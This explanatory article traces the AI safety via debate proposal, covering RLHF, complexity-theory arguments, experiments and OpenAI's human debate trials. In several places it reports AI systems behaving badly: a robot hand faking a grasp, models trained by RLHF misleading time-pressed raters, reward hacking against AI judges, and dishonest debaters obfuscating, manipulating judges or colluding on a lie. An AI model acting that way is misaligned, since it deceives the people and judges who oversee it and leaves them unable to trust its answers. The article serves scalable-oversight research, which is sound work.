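# How the AI safety via debate proposal spread beyond its originators

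## Why people need help to supervise AI answers they cannot check

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two AI debaters argue against each other, and a judge who is less capable or less informed than they are picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*. Researchers also use "debate" for a separate line of research in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote, with no judge to persuade.

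The proposal responds to a weakness in how developers train language models. The training depends on someone being able to tell a good answer from a bad one.

### Training on human ratings

In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical score and shifts towards whatever scored well. For many tasks nobody can write a formula for the score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from people's choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip this way. The robot began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A separate model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the robot's reward. The training took about 900 choices and less than an hour of the person's time.

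For language models the basic recipe has three steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out:

1. Developers train a model until it can follow a user's questions.
2. People compare pairs of its answers, and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model towards answers that score higher.

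RLHF is now one part of a longer process. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the result. In other areas they still need a person's judgement, and the model can only become as good as that judgement allows.

OpenAI ran into the problem in 2017, when a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers noticed this, so they were able to fix it by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

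Suppose a model writes a research report with several hundred claims, one of which is false. The report cites a real study but reverses cause and effect in describing it, and the conclusion depends on that claim. A rater who has one afternoon to check the report looks up a few references, finds no problems, and prefers it to a more cautious report that contains no error. The reward model learns from this preference, and the next round of training produces more reports like the one with the error.

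Experts do miss such errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written reports that answered the specialists' own research questions, in fields where they had published. The researchers hid test claims among them that they already knew to be true or false. Four in five of these test claims contained a planted error of a kind that real models make. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, even though they knew their full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Checking one claim can take hours, so lack of time probably explains part of this result. The specialists did much better when they had a specific dispute to settle. An AI checker that disagreed with the recorded verdict had to submit its evidence, and the specialist ruled on it. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy on the test claims reached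 90.9%, though the AI checkers also became stronger each round.

Ordinary RLHF gives models an incentive to exploit what raters miss, but how far it teaches them to do so is less certain, and one experiment probably overstates the effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. After RLHF, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs, while the models hardly became more accurate. However, the training code cut the stories so short that in an estimated 88% of cases the remaining text did not contain the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. When the training was rerun with the full text and a newer model, accuracy on the story questions rose above 70% and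 the misleading behaviour no longer appeared in training. That rerun covered only one of the three set-ups and used no human raters. Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read it.

### Reward hacking and AI judges

The robot hand's behavior is an example of reward hacking, in which a model in training scores higher by exploiting errors in how it is graded rather than by doing the task better. The risk grows with more training because each attempt gives the model another chance to find such an error.

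Developers increasingly use models to grade answers. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the reward instead of a person. The name comes from Anthropic's work on Constitutional AI, in which a language model compared answers against a written list of principles. AI feedback is cheaper than human feedback, but its errors are different. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy with little bias, while AI ratings are more consistent but more biased. Noise tends to average out over thousands of comparisons, but the model in training can learn to exploit a bias that recurs every time.

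*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model judging whether each final answer was correct. In the ordinary RLAIF runs, the reward kept rising after the share of correct answers had begun to fall. The researchers could not have known when to stop without an answer key, which they kept out of the training.

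Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks their supervisors cannot check directly. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish between using it to train a model so that honesty is its best policy and using it to catch false statements when the model is already in use. Debate is the best-known proposal, and its inventors intended it mainly for training. Iterated amplification, an alternative, builds the training signal for a hard question from answers to easier sub-questions.

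Debate borrows its training method from board games. Chess is a zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. A debate can be scored the same way. Kenton and colleagues asked their judge for eight separate votes, and if six went to the first debater, that debater received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one rather than zero, but this doesn't change the incentives. Debate also borrows self-play, in which a system learns by playing against itself, so its opponent is always exactly as strong as it is. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go this way.

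Self-play on the research report would reward the same model for defending the report in one role and attacking it in the other. A critic as capable as the author has a fair chance of finding the sentence that reverses cause and effect. The judge could then examine that sentence and its source instead of several hundred claims. This helps only if the judge can recognise the valid objection and the author cannot obscure it with a plausible reply.

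### Polynomial time, NP and PSPACE

The theory of debate describes the judge's limits using computational complexity, which classifies problems by how the computation needed to solve them grows with the size of the input.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. For example, multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes roughly *n*² steps, so numbers twice as long need about four times the work. Trying every setting of *n* switches does not run in polynomial time, because it takes 2ⁿ steps and each extra switch doubles the work. Computer scientists treat polynomial time as a rough stand-in for "feasible", and the class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.

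NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a short proof that somebody can check in polynomial time. One example is deciding whether some selection of sixty unpaid invoices adds up to exactly the amount of a bank transfer. There are more than a billion billion selections to try, but anyone given the right one can confirm it by adding up the invoices. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding such selections in general.

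PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in Go when the number of turns is limited. A computer can do this by playing through all possible games one after another. It has to remember only the current game and a few notes about each move, so it needs little memory but an enormous amount of time. Nobody knows of a short proof that would let someone check the answer. A full winning strategy would have to list the first player's answer to every reply, then to every reply after that, and the list would be far too long to read.

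Irving and colleagues compared these complexity classes with levels of supervision. P corresponds to supervision by a person who can produce the right answer, and NP to supervision by a person who can only recognise it when shown, as in RLHF. PSPACE corresponds to debate, because a novice who cannot evaluate a single move in Go can still watch two strong players finish the game and count the score.

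### How researchers test debate

Experimenters need to know the right answer to tell whether a judge has reached it. Most experiments therefore use questions with known answers, typically offering one right and one wrong option, and count how often the judge chooses correctly. Debate is intended for questions that have no answer key, so applying these results to its intended use always involves extrapolating. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles, and they describe its transfer to fields where answers are harder to check as a hypothesis.

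The debaters must also have some advantage over the judge, since otherwise the judge would not need them. One way to create this advantage is to let the debaters read a text that the judge cannot. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions about science fiction stories roughly 27,700 characters long. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and the short, certified quotations they chose to reveal. Because the stories were invented, general knowledge was almost no help.

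Hiding a text from the judge is a substitute for the advantage that matters most, the AI's greater ability. When OpenAI announced the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), it acknowledged that its test used a gap in knowledge to stand in for a gap in capabilities. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, argued that experiments should vary ability too, since future systems will probably surpass people in reasoning and creativity as well as in knowledge. A judge who cannot see the text may benefit just because the debaters quote the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage weakens once the judge can read the text, which suggests that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than checking it better.

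In the other design, everyone sees the same material, but the judge is weaker than the debaters. Elasky and colleagues measured the difference in ability by having each model solve the problems alone. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, the debater Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% and its judge, Opus 4.5, solved 28.8%. With human judges, the difference varies by subject as well as by person, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured each judge's accuracy on the relevant sub-topics before the debate.

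### What to compare debate with

Researchers have used at least five comparisons to evaluate debate, and a better result for debate means something different in each. If judges are right 75% of the time after hearing debates and 60% of the time alone, the debates seem to have helped. But if they are also right 75% of the time after listening to a single adviser, the opponent has added nothing.

| Comparison | What the judge has to go on | What it means if debate scores higher |
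|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the text | The question and the possible answers | The arguments contained useful information |
| Judge alone, with the text | The same, plus the full source | Debate beats reading the source oneself |
| Consultancy | One adviser, assigned the right or wrong answer at random | Debate beats an adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, who chooses which answer to defend | An opponent improves on ordinary one-sided advice |
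| Double consultancy | Two advisers, one for each answer, who do not respond to each other | The exchange adds something beyond hearing both sides |

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person hears from one unreliable expert and cannot check what the expert says. It became the usual comparison for debate, though it is easy to beat. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object that beating consultancy shows little except that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. Kenton and colleagues, who used consultancy in their 2024 experiments, also thought it was probably a weak baseline.

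Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed letting the adviser choose which side to argue, which is close to what happens in ordinary RLHF. If the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood, an adviser rewarded for being convincing will choose the truth, and no opponent is necessary. Roger concluded that a debate protocol should have to beat this simpler arrangement. A researcher who had assigned the adviser's side at random replied that doing so helps measure what supervision adds. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it also scores 90% without adding any supervision. Another reply questioned whether the truth is easier to defend. A non-expert might find a proof that √3 is rational just as plausible as a proof that it is irrational, and notice the problem only when the two are side by side. The main disagreement seems to be whether a false argument looks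 less convincing even when the judge sees it alone, since open consultancy works when it does and debate is needed otherwise.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest measuring the incentive to be honest instead of the judge's accuracy. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the judge gives the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*₀ the probability that the judge gives the false answer after an AI has argued for that. Their score is log *p*₁ − log *p*₀. For example, probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 give a score of about 0.29. A positive score means the AI has more incentive to argue for the true answer. In a small trial on 100 school mathematics problems, consultancy scored lower than a judge who heard no arguments, so a method could outscore consultancy without improving on no arguments.

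Double consultancy, which presents both sides without requiring them to answer each other, is a more demanding test of debate than consultancy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), it closed most of the accuracy gap between consultancy and debate, so much of debate's apparent benefit in that experiment came from presenting both sides.

Research since 2018 raises two questions about debate. The first is whether it brings a weak judge closer to the truth than simpler help would, and still does so when training has made the debaters more persuasive. The second is who has spread the idea. Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the proposal, still argues for it, and the strength of the evidence depends partly on whether other groups took it up for their own reasons.

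## The 2018 proposal at OpenAI

OpenAI announced the debate proposal on 3 May 2018. Irving and colleagues spent most of their paper analysing the idea. Their only measured results came from a game about pictures of handwritten digits, because language models could not yet sustain a useful argument.

### The rules of the game

The basic version has two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, and a human judge.

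1. Alice and Bob both see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements until they reach a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Both debaters choose what to argue for, so the rules do not force either to lie. A debater can win by refuting only its opponent's weakest point and ignoring the rest, which keeps debates short. Competitive debating, by contrast, penalises a team for leaving points unanswered. Irving and colleagues warned, though, that a judge might still believe an emotionally convincing point after the opponent had shown a different one to be misleading.

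The answers can be long. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagined two debaters who each write a 300-page book. If one book contains a malicious argument somewhere in the middle, the other debater can win just by pointing to it, so the best opening move is to write a book without such an argument.

Debates are needed mainly during training. Afterwards, a debater can answer a question and stop, because the answer is the first move of the game. Someone who wanted more certainty could run a thousand debates on the question, or judge a few themselves. During training, a reward model could stand in for human judges most of the time, as in RLHF.

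All this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They assumed this without proving it, and said only experiments could show whether it holds in a particular setting. If it does, they also hoped that both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they can at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. They hoped that self-play would find something close to that equilibrium, and that the resulting debaters would be about as capable as AI trained with no safety measures. Any of these hopes could fail even if the central claim is true.

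### A debate about where to go on holiday

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge initially favours Bob. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, which puts Alaska ahead. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali leads again. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned the passport.

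A complete comparison would also cover the beaches, the weather in February, every other destination, and the objections to each. Irving and colleagues describe all these arguments as a tree that branches at every reply. The judge sees only one path through the tree, and that path is evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters chose their strongest replies. If Bob had known a more damaging objection to Alaska, Bob would have used it. Shah (2018), in *The Alignment Newsletter #6*, wrote that it was at first "quite unintuitive" how debate picks out a particular path.

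Suppose Alice answers Alaska, Bob answers Bali, and Alice realises halfway through the debate that Hawaii is better than both. She loses if she switches, since Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. Worley (2018), in *Thoughts on AI safety via debate*, considered this a critical flaw, because Bob wins even though one of the debaters has found a better answer. Training partly answers the objection, since its purpose is to produce good opening answers, and Alice can learn from the loss to open with Hawaii in later games. The objection is stronger when people want the best answer to a new question from a single debate.

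Wei Dai, an early commenter on the proposal, asked why Alice would mention the passport at all, knowing that Bob had a good reply. Irving conceded that the example was overly simple and shared Wei Dai's dissatisfaction at not knowing what a nearly perfect debate would look like.

### How debate could reach PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time and outputs true or false, to see what a judge with limited computation could decide in principle. They put no limit on the debaters' computation.

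On its own, H can answer only questions in P. If Alice can supply a piece of evidence, *x*, H can answer any question in NP by checking *x*. If Bob can then reply with *y*, Alice has to find an *x* that holds up against every possible *y*. Logicians write "there is an *x*" as ∃*x* and "for every *y*" as ∀*y*, and call ∃ and ∀ quantifiers. Each further move in the debate adds another quantifier.

| Moves | What has to be true for Alice to win | Problems this can solve |
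|---|---|---|
| 0 | H(*q*) | P |
| 1 | ∃*x* H(*q*, *x*) | NP |
| 2 | ∃*x* ∀*y* H(*q*, *x*, *y*) | Σ₂P |
| A fixed number, *n* | *n* alternating quantifiers, then H | ΣₙP |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alternating quantifiers of that number, then H | PSPACE |

*q* is the question, and Σ₂P and ΣₙP are levels of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP.

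A formula with three variables, each either true or false, is small enough to play out in full:

∃*x* ∀*y* ∃*z*: (*x* or *y* is true) and (*y* and *z* are different)

Alice claims that the formula is true and Bob claims that it is false.

1. Alice sets *x* to true, which satisfies the first condition whatever Bob does.
2. Bob sets *y* to true.
3. Alice sets *z* to false, so that *y* and *z* are different.
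4. The judge puts in the three values, finds that both conditions hold, and declares Alice the winner.

If Bob had set *y* to false, Alice would have set *z* to true and still won. Bob cannot win against good play because the formula is true. But if Alice had opened by setting *x* to false, Bob could have set *y* to false. The first condition would then have failed, and the judge would have declared a true formula false. The order of moves also matters, because if Alice had to choose *z* before Bob chose *y*, Bob could copy Alice's value and win.

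Three variables have eight combinations, so a judge could try them all. A hundred variables have more than 10³⁰, but the judge of a debate still checks only the one that the players arrived at.

The proof that debate reaches PSPACE generalises this game. By a standard theorem, every yes-or-no question in PSPACE is equivalent to a formula of this kind, with a polynomial number of alternating quantifiers and a final condition that a program can check in polynomial time. That program acts as the judge. If the formula is true, Alice always has a move that keeps the remaining formula true whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can always keep it false, so with perfect play Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

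Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can narrow down a large dispute. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The second figure should be 10, so Bob challenges it. Alice has to split that range in two and give a count for each half, and at least one of the new counts must also be wrong. Bob keeps challenging a false count until a single number is left, perhaps 91, which Alice has counted as prime. The judge checks it and finds that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 halvings.

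Bob can do this only if he knows the correct count for each range. For numbers up to *n* binary digits long, the best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes roughly 2^(*n*/2) steps, which soon becomes impossible as *n* grows. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and later protocols limit how much the honest debater has to compute.

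The proof also assumes a judge who never makes a mistake. It lets the designer choose a judging program to suit each problem, whereas a human judge brings the same abilities and biases to every debate. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their theory left out the judge's errors and the debaters' limits, and they called the complexity results "analogies only".

### Experiments with pictures

The quantitative experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues first trained two small neural networks as judges, one to recognise a digit from six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random, and the other from four. They did not train either judge further once the debates began.

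The two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels, three each in the six-pixel game, and the judge then picked whichever of the two digits looked more likely. In one game, the image showed a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the bottom curve, which a 5 and a 6 share. The honest debater revealed pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s are blank, and won.

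| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar not committed to one digit | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The liar did much worse when it had to name its digit at the start, even though it got credit for a win if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. An honest debater who knows that the lie is a 6 can look for pixels that rule out a 6. Without that commitment, the liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit, so the honest debater has to rule out all nine at once. In most of the successful lies, the liar claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that this was because debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one.

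The result is impressive in that half the pixels came from an opponent trying to mislead the judge, but it is limited evidence about debates in language. Every revealed pixel was accurate, whereas debaters using language can make false, ambiguous or irrelevant statements. The debaters were also search programs rather than trained models. Before each move, they tried out 10,000 continuations and could consult the judge every time, which no debater could do with a person. Because the comparison was with random pixels rather than a single adviser, the experiment could not show how much of the improvement required an opponent.

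OpenAI also built a website where three people could play a game closer to a real argument. Two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters could say anything and draw rectangles to show where things were, but each could reveal only one pixel. Suppose Alice honestly says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green just above or below the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. In informal games at OpenAI, the honest player usually won.

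Shah reported that one outside player, Vaniver, came away more optimistic about debate but worried that it worked because the examples were so simple. Some disputes could not be settled by a single pixel. Whiskers are good evidence of a cat, but one light pixel cannot show whiskers. Debaters could also agree on every colour and disagree about what it meant, with one saying that a dark patch was the nose and the other that it was fur on the chest. In those cases the judge had to know something about animals. In one game Vaniver argued, honestly, that the animal had a tortoiseshell colouring that dogs cannot have, and noted that a confident liar could have invented a similar fact. Wei Dai thought an honest debater could sometimes deal with this by pointing the judge to a textbook, but did not know what to do when no such source existed.

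### Debate and iterated amplification

Debate grew out of another OpenAI proposal, iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, published a few months later. Amplification also tries to train a model on questions too hard for a person, but it has no opponent:

1. A person splits a hard question into easier sub-questions.
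2. The current model answers the sub-questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that combined answer directly.
5. The person repeats the process with the improved model, which can now help with harder questions.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering questions with access to a model M. In the version it calls imitative amplification, M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M). Christiano and colleagues showed that amplification could learn complex behaviours in algorithmic tasks, but did not test it on questions in ordinary language.

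Irving described in the Future of Life Institute interview how one proposal led to the other. When an AI's answer is too hard to judge, developers could train a second module to explain it. But that explanation might also be hard to judge, and so might an explanation of it. This seemed endless and inefficient until DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo showed how well search and competitive games worked. Irving realised that if each module looked for flaws in the one before, the chain would become a zero-sum game. One of Irving's co-authors had been arguing for debates since 2015 on related grounds. An error deep in a tree of sub-questions might never come up in amplification training, but an opponent in a debate would have a reason to steer towards it.

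In theory, debate and amplification are equally powerful. A game of polynomial length can settle the problems in PSPACE, and so can a computer that splits questions into sub-questions to a polynomial depth. In practice, the two methods need different things from people. Irving gave the example of evaluators who compare job applicants and don't realise that they favour white-sounding names. In amplification, they would have to think of asking whether the name had influenced them, which they might never do, whereas in debate an AI could raise the possibility.

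An opponent can also shorten the process. If a judge can compare any two holiday destinations, debate can find the best one in two moves, because Bob wins by naming anywhere better than Alice's choice. Amplification would need rounds of comparisons, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations. But this advantage assumes that Bob can find the better destination. Irving's example was a world with exactly one black swan. Alice says that there are none and that Bob could point to one if there were. If Bob is too weak to find it, Alice wins with a false claim.

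Irving and colleagues thought debate and amplification could borrow from each other. In amplification, the module that asks sub-questions could be trained to look for inconsistencies, as an opponent in a debate would, and debaters could learn from statements written by people. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as closely related to amplification and to factored cognition, the research organisation Ought's name for splitting a difficult task into parts a person can manage.

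### What the originators and their critics worried about

Irving told the Future of Life Institute that human flaws were the most important reason for concern. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a false opening statement that the judge likes may survive any reply. Irving and colleagues suggested using several judges, giving more weight to the better ones, and training people to judge. They also wanted judges to reward a debater who could show that a question was too hard to settle, though debates become useless if that argument succeeds too often. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, still includes "good human input" among the things debate needs.

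Judges may also have to rule on arguments they do not understand. Suppose Alice says that a proof thousands of pages long is wrong and that its first mistake is on page 1729. Bob says that the step there follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to a single inference full of terms the judge has never seen. The judge may still be able to check its logical form, and Alice cannot move her complaint elsewhere because she has named that step as the first mistake. Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy. It also relies on Alice being able to find the mistake. Finding mistakes became a serious difficulty in later human trials, when debaters met long arguments with an error that neither side could locate, known as obfuscated arguments.

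Some questions do not fit the game well because their answers rest on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues proposed that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack only the overstated ones. Wei Dai replied that this would still favour the attacker. If Alice makes ten points and estimates her confidence honestly but imperfectly, about half the estimates will be too high. Bob can ignore five of the points, spend twice as long on each of the others, and attack the worst estimate among them. Answers that depend on a lot of weak evidence would then lose more often than they should. A co-author replied to Dai and was fairly optimistic about finding a fix, such as training models to predict how a debate on each point would end.

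Randomness causes a related problem. Two debaters can check a long simulation by repeatedly halving it, just as they check a count of primes, but only if each step has one correct result. If the steps involve chance, a dishonest debater can choose a plausible outcome at every step and reach an end state that would almost never happen. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also worried about training. If both debaters became honest, they might forget how to refute lies because they no longer encountered any. One could then return to lying and win for a while. Keeping a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but they knew of no theory that guaranteed self-play would converge. Debate also requires more computation than training a model to answer directly, so developers might prefer a less safe method that requires less computation.

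Irving and colleagues admitted that training a very capable AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but then the two could agree on the same lie. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something harmful. If Alice tried to manipulate the judge over several sentences, they thought Bob could win by exposing the attempt. Wei Dai questioned whether Bob would recognise the manipulation in time. The same co-author agreed that short statements help but was "not sold on debate as a defense against this kind of attack".

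Wei Dai pointed out that if statements must be short, a debate about a large piece of software would need an impractical number of them. If the developers also limited the number of statements, the debaters would favour programs that are easy to defend briefly, perhaps because they are small and fast, over programs with a good overall design. Irving accepted that this bias existed, but said one could also call it a bias towards answers people can be confident of.

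Academics interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* (2018) were interested but cautious. Vincent Conitzer of Duke University called the work early and promising. Ariel Procaccia of Carnegie Mellon University thought it might put "the cart before the horse", because AI systems may need a good grasp of human values before they can debate them in a way people understand. Iyad Rahwan of MIT expected trouble with circular arguments and with automating argument in natural language, then an unsolved problem. Language models have since weakened Procaccia's objection and Rahwan's concern about natural language, because they learn a great deal about human values from text before any debate training begins, though they may not act on those values.

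Beth Barnes gave a seminar on the debate proposal at the University of Cambridge on 9 May 2018, six days after the announcement. By March 2019 Irving was looking for social scientists to help run proper experiments with people, because nobody on the project had experience running such experiments. OpenAI had by then tried a few informal debates between experts. In one, about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP, Irving argued for the true answer. The judge had slightly misunderstood the question at the start but hardly spoke, so nobody noticed, and Irving had a harder case to make. He concluded that judges probably need to talk to the debaters during the debate.

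## First human trials and the obfuscated arguments problem, 2019–2020

Irving and Askell (2019), both then at OpenAI, argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that researchers should test debate with people instead of waiting for AI systems that could debate in ordinary language. Two people could play the AI debaters, one arguing for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, while a third judged. This would be a psychology experiment with no machine learning involved.

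Irving and Askell mainly wanted to know whether people judge well enough for debate to work. They expected debate to amplify a judge's strengths and weaknesses. It would lead to better answers if the judge dropped a bias once somebody pointed it out. If the judge enjoyed having the bias confirmed, debaters would learn to confirm it, and the answers would get worse. They said their intuition was that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. If people were below the threshold, developers would still have time to choose another method.

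Irving and Askell worried most that experiments with human debaters would make debate look better than it is. Many people lie badly, so an honest debater might beat a human liar and still lose to a trained AI. In OpenAI's cat-and-dog game, for example, a judge could ask both players to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy when describing a real photograph but hard when inventing one. They therefore wanted practised debaters, plausible wrong answers, and questions that neither side could settle by writing out a complete proof.

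### The trials at OpenAI

OpenAI ran trials of this kind in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano, Irving and a fourth colleague described them in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020).

At first, debaters exchanged free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the transcripts, but they rushed. The team switched to clever, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still did not work reliably. The team then dropped its plan to compare judges' accuracy with and without a debate, and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. A small improvement over a baseline would not have shown that honesty has the built-in advantage the theory predicts.

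From then on, team members and contractors did most of the debating. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but mislead most people. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed the answer but nobody on the team could explain it.

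Dishonest debaters often won. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question, which used up time and changed the subject. Dishonest debaters also did well when they were first to propose how to break down the problem. Each of their claims could then be true while the breakdown led to the wrong answer.

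The team, and later Barnes and Christiano, added a rule for each problem they found.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Dodged questions or pretended not to understand them | Each side makes a few short claims, and every round narrows the debate to one disputed claim |
| Made true claims that together suggested something false | Debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
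| Changed the meaning of a word depending on which claim was under attack | Cross-examination |
| Kept returning to the same point so that the debate never ended | A debater pays a little of its score to choose the topic of the next round |
| Overstated its certainty | Debaters score points for accurate probabilities |

Under the rules of late 2019, both debaters wrote two to four claims at the same time, in no more than 250 characters, and then objected to each other's claims. A debater could accept or contest an objection. The next round dealt with one contested objection, and whoever won the last and narrowest round won the debate. The team told judges to assume at least one debater was completely honest, so judges could treat anything both sides agreed on as true.

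The payment rule relies on what the debaters know. An honest debater who has spotted an error can pay to steer the debate towards it and earns the money back by winning. A dishonest debater facing a correct argument can keep paying without finding an error.

The probability rule corrects a bias towards confident claims. Suppose something is true 98% of the time, and one debater says 98% while the other says 99.99%. If the judge picks whichever estimate was closer to the outcome, the exaggerator wins 98 times out of 100. With logarithmic scoring, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over the other debater in each of those 98 cases but loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, and so has a much lower total score.

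In 2020 the researchers also recruited judges through Positly, another online service. They accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate questions would still be hard for them. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes invited outsiders to look for weaknesses in the debate rules and offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters. If the rules held up, Barnes planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

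The trials are better evidence of how debates fail than of how often they fail, because the team changed the rules whenever it found a problem and did not publish an accuracy rate for the judges. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination deals with a debater who uses one word in two senses. In a version of the ice puzzle, a debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. "The iceberg" could mean the ice alone, which does displace more water once the air has gone, or the ice and air together, which does not. The debater could say the phrase meant the ice alone when the opponent attacked the claim about displacement, and the ice and air together when the opponent attacked the claim about overflowing.

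The same trick is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, because there are three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are really only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Cross-examination would work like this:

1. The system saves a copy of the debater at the moment it makes the claim.
2. The opponent asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5.
3. The copy has to answer without knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack.
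4. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the addition, because the debater has counted 5 twice. If it says no, the opponent attacks the second count, because only 7 is left.
5. If the copy gives different answers when the opponent repeats the question, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers that a debater chooses to quote. Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but the list would have been impossibly long. Chelsea Voss, a colleague who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning an earlier version of the debater instead.

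The researchers could not save copies of human debaters, so they needed substitutes. One was to return to an earlier round whenever a debater gave an unexpected answer and replay the debate from there, which relied on both sides acting in good faith. Another was to put debaters in teams of two and question a partner who had seen the debate only up to the original claim. The researchers had not yet tried this second method when they described it.

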